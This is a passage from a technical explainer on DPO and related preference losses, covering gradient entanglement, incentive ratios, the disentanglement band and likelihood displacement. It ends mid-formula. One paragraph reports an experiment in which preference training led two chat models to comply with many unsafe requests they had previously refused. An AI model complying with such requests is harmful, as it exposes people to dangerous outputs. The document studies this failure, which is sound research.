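# How pairwise preference losses couple preferred and dispreferred responses, and how clipped and decoupled losses try to separate them

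## What does a pairwise preference loss ask of a language model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has rated one answer above the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons so that it can score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards answers with high scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss, a formula whose value training reduces. That loss depends on the two answers only through the difference between their scores, so training can lower the probability of the better answer along with that of the worse one. Several later losses try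 to prevent this, for instance by clipping each answer's score separately or by giving each answer its own loss term.

DPO spread quickly because it needs fewer computing resources than classic RLHF. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once for classic RLHF and two for DPO. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B all used DPO or a variant. He judges that reinforcement learning gives slightly better results, but that developers keep using DPO-like methods because they are simple and allow quick experiments.

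### Log-probabilities and gradient steps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Llama 3's vocabulary holds about 128,000 tokens, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note in their tutorial. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

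π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The symbol π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the model being trained. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is their product, 0.68. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 10⁻³⁰, so it is easier to use the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability z = log π(y|x) is −0.38 for the short response and −69 for the long one. Log-probabilities are measured in nats, and adding one nat multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7.

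Training changes the model's parameters θ, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. The gradient of a loss L is the direction in parameter space in which L rises fastest, and a gradient step moves a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

For a small step size η, this lowers the loss by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient. Practical optimisers refine this basic rule. The probabilities of all responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that changes one response's probability usually changes many others. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt also sum to 1, so when some rise, the total probability of the rest must fall.

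Pre-training applies such steps to a vast body of text, using the text's negative log-probability as the loss. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same loss to example answers, such as "Washington, DC" for a question about the capital of the United States. It leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions. SFT raises the log-probability of the example answers but gives the model no information about which answers to avoid. When Rafailov and colleagues used this loss to fine-tune an SFT summarisation model further on only the better-rated summaries, the model improved little.

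### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair holds two responses to the same prompt x. The preferred one is written y_w and the dispreferred one y_l (w and l stand for winner and loser). In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response advises the student to apologize politely, explain and give a new date. The dispreferred response begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time" and adds that professors have to put up with it.

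In the original procedure, the SFT model writes both responses and human labellers choose between them. Many datasets now use models instead of human labellers. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took preferred responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and dispreferred ones from a much smaller model of the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. In either case, the label only indicates which response is better, so both may be good or both poor.

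To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response winning a comparison depends on the two rewards as follows:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each response a 0.5 chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 0.73 chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 0.95 chance. The same formula follows if a judge perceives each reward with independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the larger perceived reward.

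Developers fit a reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it. Rewards of 101 and 100, for example, predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0. Fitting the model therefore estimates the gap between two responses' rewards but leaves their absolute level undetermined.

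### From reward maximisation to the DPO loss

With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts:

maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over responses sampled from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and equals the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same samples. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to the text it was fitted on, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

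This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β = log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

The denominator on the right is the reference model's probability, scaled up for high-reward responses and down for low-reward ones. If these scaled values summed to 1 over all responses, the whole average would be a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. They do not sum to 1, so one divides them by their sum,

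Z(x) = Σ over all y of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is the normalising constant. It depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on π, so dividing by it does not change which policy is best. The best policy is therefore

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁰² possible responses of just twenty tokens. The step that makes DPO possible is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

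r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute because it depends only on the probabilities that two models give to one response. The second term, β log Z(x), is still impractical to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose a prompt allows only three responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and −1, and let β = 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 1.36, 0.30 and 0.07, so Z(x) is 1.73 and the best policy has probabilities 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The log-ratios of new to old probability are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Each is lower than the response's reward by log Z(x) = 0.55, but the gaps between neighbouring log-ratios are exactly 1,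 the same as the gaps between rewards, because log Z(x) cancels. Recovering a reward from a single response requires Z(x) or a substitute for it, which is a difficulty for losses that score each response separately.

Substituting the differences into the Bradley–Terry model, with the policy in training π_θ in place of the unknown best policy, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

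The two terms inside the sigmoid are the implicit rewards of the preferred response, r_w, and the dispreferred response, r_l. Their difference, r_w − r_l, is the margin. The loss is thus the same one developers already used to fit reward models, with the language model's own log-ratios as the rewards.

In principle, leaving out Z(x) loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. They also prove that, if the reference model gives every response some probability, each family of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one member of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). For that member, Z(x) equals 1.

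### A worked pair

When β is small, even large changes in probability produce modest rewards. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that training then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 nats and lowers that of the dispreferred one by 5 nats. The rewards become +0.5 and −0.5, the margin is 1, and the loss is −log σ(1), about 0.31. The implied probability that the preferred response is better has risen only from 50% to 73%, although the policy's probability of producing that response has risen by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and its probability of producing the dispreferred one has fallen by the same factor.

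The same loss of 0.31 can arise in other ways. The margin is also 1 if the preferred response gains 15 nats and the dispreferred one gains 5, or if the preferred response loses 5 nats and the dispreferred one loses 15. In the last case, the model is 148 times less likely to write the preferred response than it was before training.

### Coupled and decoupled losses

DPO belongs to a large class of losses with the form

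coupled loss: L = ℓ(r_w − r_l)

where ℓ is some function of one number, in DPO's case −log σ. A decoupled loss is instead a sum of one term for each response:

decoupled loss: L = ℓ_w(r_w) + ℓ_l(r_l)

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call coupled losses entangled and decoupled losses disentangled. Their template for coupled losses is somewhat more general than the formula above, since it also allows a transformation of each log-probability before the subtraction, a constant offset and a separate term for the preferred response. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) makes the same distinction but calls the two classes pairwise and pointwise. It treats DPO as pairwise, and defines pointwise methods as those that raise the probability of preferred responses and lower that of dispreferred ones without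 regard to the gap between them.

A simple decoupled loss uses the sigmoid twice, as −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l). Its first term falls as the preferred response's reward rises, and its second falls as the dispreferred response's reward drops. Applied to the worked pair and its two alternatives, it separates cases that DPO treats as equal:

| Change in log-probability, preferred and dispreferred (nats) | Implicit rewards | Margin | DPO loss | Decoupled loss |
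|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and −5 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| +15 and +5 | +1.5 and +0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.18 |
| −5 and −15 | −0.5 and −1.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.18 |

Chen and colleagues describe three ways a margin can grow: the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, both become more likely with the preferred one rising faster, or both become less likely with the preferred one falling more slowly. They regard the first as the natural aim for a model that has already been through SFT, though not the best in every case. In *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, Lambert singles out the last as a risk of DPO, since a model can reach a lower loss while the preferred response becomes less likely.

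In the derivation of DPO, the best policy gives every response a definite probability, determined by the rewards of all possible responses and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. A typical dataset has only one pair for each prompt, so the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the dispreferred response. Minimising the loss widens this gap but does not determine the probability of either response, because responses outside the pair can gain or lose any amount of probability without changing the loss on that pair, as long as the gap stays the same.

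## Why does the update to the preferred response depend on the dispreferred one?

Under the DPO loss, the change in the preferred response's log-probability depends on the dispreferred response for three reasons. First, a single weight, computed from both implicit rewards, scales the gradients for both responses. Second, the same parameters determine both responses' probabilities, so an update that changes one usually changes the other. Third, the loss depends only on the margin between the implicit rewards, so it does not penalize a fall in the preferred response's log-probability if the dispreferred response's falls further. A different loss can remove the shared weight or give each response its own target, but the responses will still share parameters.

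### The gradient of the DPO loss

For one pair, the loss is −log σ(u), where u = r_w − r_l is the margin. Its derivative with respect to u is −σ(−u). Each implicit reward is β times the response's log-probability, minus a constant that comes from the reference model. Adding one nat to the preferred response's log-probability z_w therefore raises the margin by β, and adding one nat to the dispreferred response's log-probability z_l lowers it by β. Let s_w and s_l stand for the gradients of z_w and z_l with respect to the parameters. These response gradients point in the directions in which each log-probability rises fastest. The chain rule then gives the direction of a training step:

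−∇L_DPO = β σ(r_l − r_w) × (s_w − s_l)

The step moves the parameters along s_w, which raises the probability of the preferred response, and against s_l, which lowers the probability of the dispreferred one. The number in front is the weight both terms share. With β = 0.1, it is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It falls to 0.027 at a margin of 1 and 0.0007 at a margin of 5, and rises to 0.073 at a margin of −1, where the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the policy does not yet rank correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

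Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, rewrite DPO in a way that makes the shared weight easy to see. They replace the loss with a sum of two terms that has the same gradient:

−w × z_w + w × z_l

Here w is the shared weight under a stop-gradient, which treats it as a constant when computing gradients. In this form DPO has one term for each response, like a decoupled loss, but it is still coupled because w depends on both responses.

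The weight depends on the size of the margin, not on how it arose. In the previous section's worked pair, the margin was 1 when the preferred response gained 5 nats and the dispreferred one lost 5, and also when the preferred response lost 5 nats and the dispreferred one lost 15. The shared weight is 0.027 in both cases, although the preferred response became more likely in the first and less likely in the second. If the dispreferred response falls by 50 nats while the preferred one does not change, the margin reaches 5 and the push on the preferred response almost disappears.

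The weight is a positive number that multiplies the whole step, so it affects only the step's size. Whether the preferred response rises or falls depends on the step's direction, s_w − s_l, and therefore on how the two response gradients relate to each other. The gradient overlap, s_w·s_l, measures this relation. It is the inner product of the two gradients, calculated by multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding the results. A short move along s_w changes z_w in proportion to |s_w|², the squared length of s_w, and changes z_l in proportion to the overlap. When the overlap is positive, raising or lowering either response moves the other in the same direction.

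Chen and colleagues report that the overlap is typically positive in preference training. Text that the two responses share tends to increase it, and *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing frequent tokens from both gradients made the gradients less aligned at every checkpoint measured. The overlap does not come from DPO, so if it were positive, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response alone would also raise the probability of the dispreferred one, as would the preferred response's term in a decoupled loss.

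DPO adds a fixed balance between the two pushes. Any loss of the form ℓ(r_w − r_l) has derivatives with respect to z_w and z_l that are equal in size and opposite in sign, because raising z_w by some amount changes the difference exactly as much as lowering z_l by that amount. No term contains z_w alone, so even if the preferred response loses probability, the loss cannot push harder on it than on the dispreferred response.

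### Separating the loss from the model

Chen and colleagues show that the training step for any loss that depends on the two log-probabilities, coupled or decoupled, has the form

−∇L = d_w s_w − d_l s_l, with d_w = −∂L/∂z_w and d_l = ∂L/∂z_l

The response gradients s_w and s_l depend on the model and the pair. The choice of loss affects the update only through two numbers, d_w and d_l, called incentives. In DPO both incentives equal the shared weight, so the incentive ratio d_w/d_l is always 1.

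The simple decoupled loss from the previous section, −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), has incentives βσ(−r_w) and βσ(r_l). Each depends on one response only. For the worked pair and its two alternatives, with β = 0.1, the incentives are:

| Change in log-probability, preferred and dispreferred (nats) | DPO: d_w and d_l | Decoupled loss: d_w | Decoupled loss: d_l | Decoupled loss: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
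| +5 and −5 | 0.027 each | 0.038 | 0.038 | 1 |
| +15 and +5 | 0.027 each | 0.018 | 0.062 | 0.29 |
| −5 and −15 | 0.027 each | 0.062 | 0.018 | 3.4 |

The decoupled loss puts most of its weight on lowering the dispreferred response when both responses have gained probability, and on raising the preferred one when both have lost probability.

Some margin-based losses also have unequal incentives. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) divides each log-probability by the length of the response before subtracting, so its incentive ratio is the dispreferred response's length divided by the preferred one's. For a preferred response of 200 tokens and a dispreferred one of 100, the ratio is 0.5. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) adds a term that rewards a high z_w by itself, which adds a constant to d_w and raises the ratio above 1. In both losses, a single sigmoid still scales the margin's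 contribution to the two incentives, so a loss can keep this shared weight even if its ratio is not fixed at 1.

### What one step does to each response

A small change in the parameters, Δθ, changes z_w by approximately s_w·Δθ and z_l by approximately s_l·Δθ. This is a first-order approximation: it treats each log-probability as a straight-line function of the parameters over the length of one step. For a step of size η, Δθ is η(d_w s_w − d_l s_l). Substituting this gives

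Δz_w ≈ η (d_w |s_w|² − d_l s_w·s_l)

Δz_l ≈ η (d_w s_w·s_l − d_l |s_l|²)

In DPO the two incentives are the same, and one can collect them with the step size into a single positive number C = ηβσ(r_l − r_w):

Δz_w ≈ C (|s_w|² − s_w·s_l)

Δz_l ≈ C (s_w·s_l − |s_l|²)

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived these formulas in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) and named the effect gradient entanglement. Without the overlap term, each update would raise the preferred response's probability and lower the dispreferred one's.

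For illustration, suppose that |s_w|² = 4, |s_l|² = 9, the overlap is 5 and C = 0.01. The part of the step along s_w raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 0.04 nats and, through the overlap, that of the dispreferred response by 0.05. The part against s_l lowers them by 0.05 and 0.09, respectively. In total, the preferred response loses 0.01 nats, which makes it about 1% less likely, and the dispreferred response loses 0.04, which makes it about 4% less likely. The margin between them grows by 0.03, so the loss falls even though the preferred response has become less likely.

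Here, training on the preferred response alone would raise it by 0.04 and the dispreferred one by 0.05, so the model would move slightly towards the worse answer. The part of the update that lowers s_l prevents this, but it is large enough to cancel the preferred response's gain.

For a two-dimensional example, let s_w be an arrow of length 2 pointing due east. Let s_l extend 2.5 units east and about 1.7 units north, which gives it a length of 3 and an overlap of 5 with s_w. The step s_w − s_l then goes half a unit west and about 1.7 units south. The preferred response becomes more likely only when the parameters move east, so this step makes it less likely. In general, DPO makes the preferred response less likely whenever s_l extends further than s_w in the direction of s_w.

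### Three cases and a guarantee

Yuan and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of a DPO step by comparing the overlap with the two squared lengths. The examples below again use C = 0.01.

| Condition | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Example: squared lengths of s_w and s_l, overlap | Changes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap below both squared lengths | rises | falls | 4 and 9, overlap 3 | +0.01 and −0.06 |
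| Overlap between them, s_l longer | falls | falls further | 4 and 9, overlap 5 | −0.01 and −0.04 |
| Overlap between them, s_w longer | rises further | rises | 9 and 4, overlap 5 | +0.04 and +0.01 |

So when the overlap is large, whether the probabilities of both responses rise or fall depends on which gradient is longer. Yuan and colleagues observed that the dispreferred response often has the longer gradient, which makes a fall in both probabilities the more common failure. If the two gradients had the same length, their overlap could not exceed that length squared, so to first order DPO would never lower the probability of the preferred response.

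The preferred response cannot fall while the dispreferred one rises, because that would require the overlap to be larger than both squared lengths. The overlap is an inner product, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the product of the two lengths, which never exceeds the larger squared length. With lengths of 2 and 3, for instance, the overlap can be at most 6, which is below 9.

The same inequality guarantees that the margin cannot shrink. Subtracting the two DPO formulas gives the change in the margin, measured in log-probabilities:

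Δ(z_w − z_l) ≈ C (|s_w|² − 2 s_w·s_l + |s_l|²)

The bracket is the squared length of s_w − s_l, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the two response gradients are identical. For given gradient lengths, it is smallest when the overlap takes its largest possible value, |s_w||s_l|, which gives (|s_w| − |s_l|)². In the example, the bracket is 4 − 10 + 9 = 3, and multiplying by C gives the growth of 0.03.

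This guarantee applies to a small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair. A real training step averages the gradients of many pairs, and the other pairs can reduce this one's margin. Practical optimisers also rescale each parameter's update, which changes the direction of the step.

Chen and colleagues prove that the first-order formulas become exact as the step size shrinks to zero. Wang and colleagues tested the approximation in DPO runs by measuring how one training step changed the log-probabilities of responses that the finished model would later generate. The squared correlation between the first-order estimates and the actual changes was close to 1 across checkpoints.

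Yuan and colleagues found that the preferred response's log-probability can fall even when the measured gradients satisfy the condition for it to rise. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, and the fall occurred on some datasets where the two responses differed in one word and then continued identically, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same phrase with "Negative". They suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose. Such an error is most likely to reverse the sign of the predicted change when |s_w|² and the overlap are close, because the predicted change is then a small difference between two larger numbers. The formulas are therefore a better guide to why the two responses move together than to exactly where the preferred one starts to fall.

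### Which incentive ratios separate the two responses?

The general formulas also show how far the incentives would have to depart from DPO's to raise the preferred response and lower the dispreferred one in the same step. Assume that both incentives and the overlap are positive. The preferred response rises if d_w|s_w|² is greater than d_l s_w·s_l, and the dispreferred one falls if d_l|s_l|² is greater than d_w s_w·s_l. Rearranging both conditions gives a range for the incentive ratio:

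s_w·s_l / |s_w|² < d_w/d_l < |s_l|² / s_w·s_l

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the running example it runs from 5/4 = 1.25 to 9/5 = 1.8, so DPO's ratio of 1 lies below it. The table shows the effect of other ratios when η times d_l stays at 0.01 and only d_w changes.

| Incentive ratio | Preferred response (nats) | Dispreferred response (nats) | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
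| 1 (DPO) | −0.010 | −0.040 | +0.030 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −0.028 | +0.028 |
| 1.5 | +0.010 | −0.015 | +0.025 |
| 1.8 | +0.022 | 0 | +0.022 |
| 3 | +0.070 | +0.060 | +0.010 |
| 5 | +0.150 | +0.160 | −0.010 |

A higher ratio helps the preferred response but slows the margin's growth. Above 1.8 the dispreferred response begins to rise too, and above 4 it rises faster than the preferred one, so the margin shrinks. The margin formula in Chen and colleagues allows this reversal whenever the overlap exceeds |s_w|², although they describe the whole region above the band as one where both responses rise and the preferred one rises faster. The margin is guaranteed to grow when the incentives are equal, but it can shrink under a loss that weights the preferred response more heavily.

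To see what determines the width of the band, one can rewrite the overlap as ρ|s_w||s_l|. Here ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two response gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The range becomes

ρ × |s_l|/|s_w| < d_w/d_l < (1/ρ) × |s_l|/|s_w|

In the example, ρ is 5/6 and |s_l|/|s_w| is 3/2. The lower limit is 3/2 multiplied by 5/6, and the upper limit is 3/2 divided by 5/6. On a logarithmic scale, the band is centred on |s_l|/|s_w| and has width 2|log ρ|.

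As ρ approaches 1, both limits approach the centre. With the same two lengths and a cosine of 0.5, the band would extend from 0.75 to 3, which includes DPO's ratio. It would extend from 1.43 to 1.58 at a cosine of 0.95, and from 1.485 to 1.515 at 0.99. At exactly 1, the two gradients point in the same direction and only a ratio of 1.5 remains, at which the two pushes cancel and neither response moves. No choice of incentives can then raise the preferred response and lower the dispreferred one. If the cosine is zero or negative, any pair of positive incentives does both.

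DPO's ratio lies inside the band only if the cosine is less than the shorter gradient's length divided by the longer gradient's length (2/3 in the example). The more the lengths differ, the less aligned the gradients must be.

The ratio has the most room to fluctuate at the centre of the band. From 1.5, it can be multiplied or divided by up to 1.2 before either response moves the wrong way. At this ratio d_w|s_w| equals d_l|s_l|, so the two pushes have the same length in parameter space even though the incentives differ. Yuan and colleagues had already pointed out that this choice satisfies both conditions, and Chen and colleagues used it in a method called reward calibration, which rescales the incentives towards the centre during training.

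The band shifts during training because the response gradients change with the parameters and differ from pair to pair. Chen and colleagues tracked it in training runs on Pythia-410M, a small open model. Under DPO, whose incentive ratio is fixed at 1, the band's lower limit repeatedly rose above the ratio, and both log-probabilities decreased. CPO often pushed the ratio to or above the upper limit, and both log-probabilities increased.

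This agreement is encouraging but expected, because the band follows algebraically from the first-order formulas. It tests whether those formulas hold in training. There were exceptions. In a CPO run on the larger Mistral-7B, reward calibration kept the ratio largely inside the band, but both responses still lost probability over some short intervals. A decoupled loss does not guarantee a ratio inside the band, since the ratio under Direct Density Ratio Optimization, which is decoupled, was visibly outside it on Pythia-2.8B.

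### Does the dispreferred response's gradient dominate?

A common explanation of DPO's weaknesses seems to contradict the equal incentives derived above. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argue that the loss has a much larger gradient for the dispreferred response than for the preferred one, so that models learn to avoid bad answers but struggle to produce good ones. Their argument is purely mathematical, without experiments. They write x_w and x_l for the probability ratios π_θ/π_ref of the two responses, which turns the DPO loss into

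L = −log( x_w^β / (x_w^β + x_l^β) )

Differentiating with respect to each ratio gives

∂L/∂x_w = −β x_l^β / (x_w (x_w^β + x_l^β)) and ∂L/∂x_l = β x_l^(β−1) / (x_w^β + x_l^β)

The derivative for the preferred response is x_l/x_w times the size of the derivative for the dispreferred one. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the derivatives have the same size. Once the policy has a positive margin, x_l is smaller than x_w, so the derivative for the dispreferred response is larger. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of dispreferred responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones.

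Others have made the same argument with probabilities in place of ratios. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) show in *3D-Properties* that as the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero, the loss's derivative with respect to that probability grows without limit, while its derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability approaches zero. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this imbalance the root cause of DPO's limitations in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*.

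The derivatives are correct, but the conclusion about training does not follow from them. A derivative with respect to a probability measures how much the loss would change per unit of probability, and training does not adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts parameters, and the same parameter change moves a small probability by a smaller absolute amount. If P is a response's probability and s is the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of P itself is P × s. The dispreferred response's contribution to the gradient of the loss is therefore

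(∂L/∂P_l) × ∇P_l = (βσ(r_l − r_w)/P_l) × (P_l s_l) = βσ(r_l − r_w) s_l

The factor 1/P_l, which made the derivative large, cancels. The same calculation for the preferred response gives −βσ(r_l − r_w) s_w, with an equal weight. *InfoPO* (2025) overlooks this cancellation. It writes each response's contribution as ∇P/P and argues that the dispreferred one becomes extremely large as P_l approaches zero, but ∇P_l contains the same factor P_l, so it shrinks too. The shared weight also goes to zero in that limit, so both contributions shrink.

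Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (*AdaDPO*, 2026) acknowledge that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities and that the asymmetry appears only in probabilities and probability ratios. In their example, the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10 and the dispreferred one 0.02, so the loss's derivative with respect to the preferred probability is a fifth as large as its derivative with respect to the dispreferred one. Suppose that the two response gradients have equal lengths and no overlap, and that a step raises the preferred response's log-probability by 0.01 and lowers the dispreferred one's by 0.01. The preferred response's probability then rises by about 0.0010, and the dispreferred one's falls by about 0.0002. The preferred probability therefore changes five times as much in absolute terms, although its smaller derivative seemed to imply that it would change less.

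A theorem by Ma and colleagues supports this conclusion. They assign each whole response a single raw score, from which the model computes the response's probability, and assume that the gradients of these scores have similar lengths and are nearly orthogonal. Under these assumptions, a DPO step on one pair changes the two responses' scores by equal and opposite amounts.

The choice of measure affects what counts as a remedy. Equalising the derivatives with respect to the probabilities requires an incentive ratio of P_w/P_l, which is 5 in the example where P_w is 0.10 and P_l is 0.02. With the response gradients of the running example, that ratio would raise the probabilities of both responses and shrink the margin. The practical version of AdaDPO uses a length-normalised ratio capped at 2, but that cap would still be above the band's upper limit of 1.8.

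In an appendix, Yan and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into token probabilities. They find gradients on the same scale for both responses, so the imbalance does not appear at the level of individual tokens. They maintain that it still matters for whole sequences. But the gradient of a whole response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and summing them does not restore the factor 1/P.

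The dispreferred response can also dominate in a weaker sense. The length of its push is d_l|s_l|, so with equal incentives the response with the longer gradient has the stronger push. The token calculation suggests one reason that may be the dispreferred response. Raising the logit of a token with probability p increases its log-probability at a rate of 1 − p. That rate is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1, so unlikely tokens tend to contribute longer gradients. The rate never exceeds 1, whereas 1/p grows without limit as p shrinks. Whether the dispreferred response dominates in this sense depends on the model and the pair, so it has to be measured. In the running example, the dispreferred push is 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, which with an overlap of 5 is enough to lower the preferred response's probability.

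## When do both probabilities fall, and is that a fault?

Under DPO, the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses often fall together. The effect is strongest when the model's internal representations of the two responses are similar, and much of the lost probability can go to tokens that were already likely. This shift is harmless if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred response, but in one experiment it made two chat models comply with many unsafe requests that they had previously refused. A fall in both probabilities is not always an error, because the best policy makes both responses less likely when both are poor.

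In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses below its starting value. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

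### Shared text after the differing word

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probability gradients, so the overlap between two responses' gradients is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Yuan and colleagues used this to work out which tokens lower the preferred response's probability.

They begin with two one-token responses, such as "Positive" and "Negative". Both follow the same prompt, so both get their probabilities from the same distribution. Suppose that this distribution is uniform over M tokens, and that training changes only the model's last layer, which turns an internal vector h into a logit for each token. Then

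s_w·s_l = −|h|²/M and |s_w|² = |s_l|² = |h|² (M − 1)/M

The overlap is negative because the two tokens share the same total probability. A DPO step therefore raises the preferred token's probability and lowers the dispreferred token's.

Now suppose the responses are longer and differ only in one word in the middle. The tokens before that word are the same and have the same context, so their gradients cancel in s_w − s_l. At the differing word, the preferred token gains probability, as in the one-token case. The tokens after it are the same again, but their contexts differ. Yuan and colleagues assume the model gives each of these later tokens a higher probability after the preferred word than after the dispreferred one. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the preferred response pushes these logits up less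 than the dispreferred response pushes them down.

For example, suppose a shared token has probability 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.7 after the dispreferred word. Training on the preferred response raises the token's logit by 0.1 units, and training against the dispreferred response lowers it by 0.3, so it falls by 0.2 overall. If one other token holds the remaining probability, the shared token's log-probability in the preferred response falls by 0.04. At the differing word, if the preferred token has probability 0.5 and the dispreferred one 0.3, the preferred token's log-probability rises by 0.8 in the same units. Twenty such shared tokens after that word would cancel the gain, and more would make the whole preferred response less likely. This calculation assumes that logits at matching positions always move together, which is only partly true of a real model.

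Yuan and colleagues tested this prediction in their GPT-2 sentiment runs, using four formats. In each format, the dispreferred response had the same text as the preferred one but the opposite label.

| Format | Example of a preferred response | Preferred log-probability | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive." | rises | negative |
| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment." | falls | positive |
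| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | falls further | more positive |
| Prefix and suffix | "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." | does not rise | negative between the two labels, close to 1 for some shared tokens |

The results follow the predicted order. They also show that the fall comes from the text around the word carrying the preference, not from the word itself. This surrounding text does not affect which response is better.

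Yuan and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred summaries both fell, and they moved up and down together from step to step. Losses that add a term for the preferred summary, such as CPO, raised its log-probability on the same data, so the data alone did not make a fall inevitable.

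### Similar hidden embeddings

Most preference pairs differ in far more than one word, so counting shared tokens is a poor way to find the pairs that cause trouble. Razin and colleagues derived a measure from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it computes each next-token distribution. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

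CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

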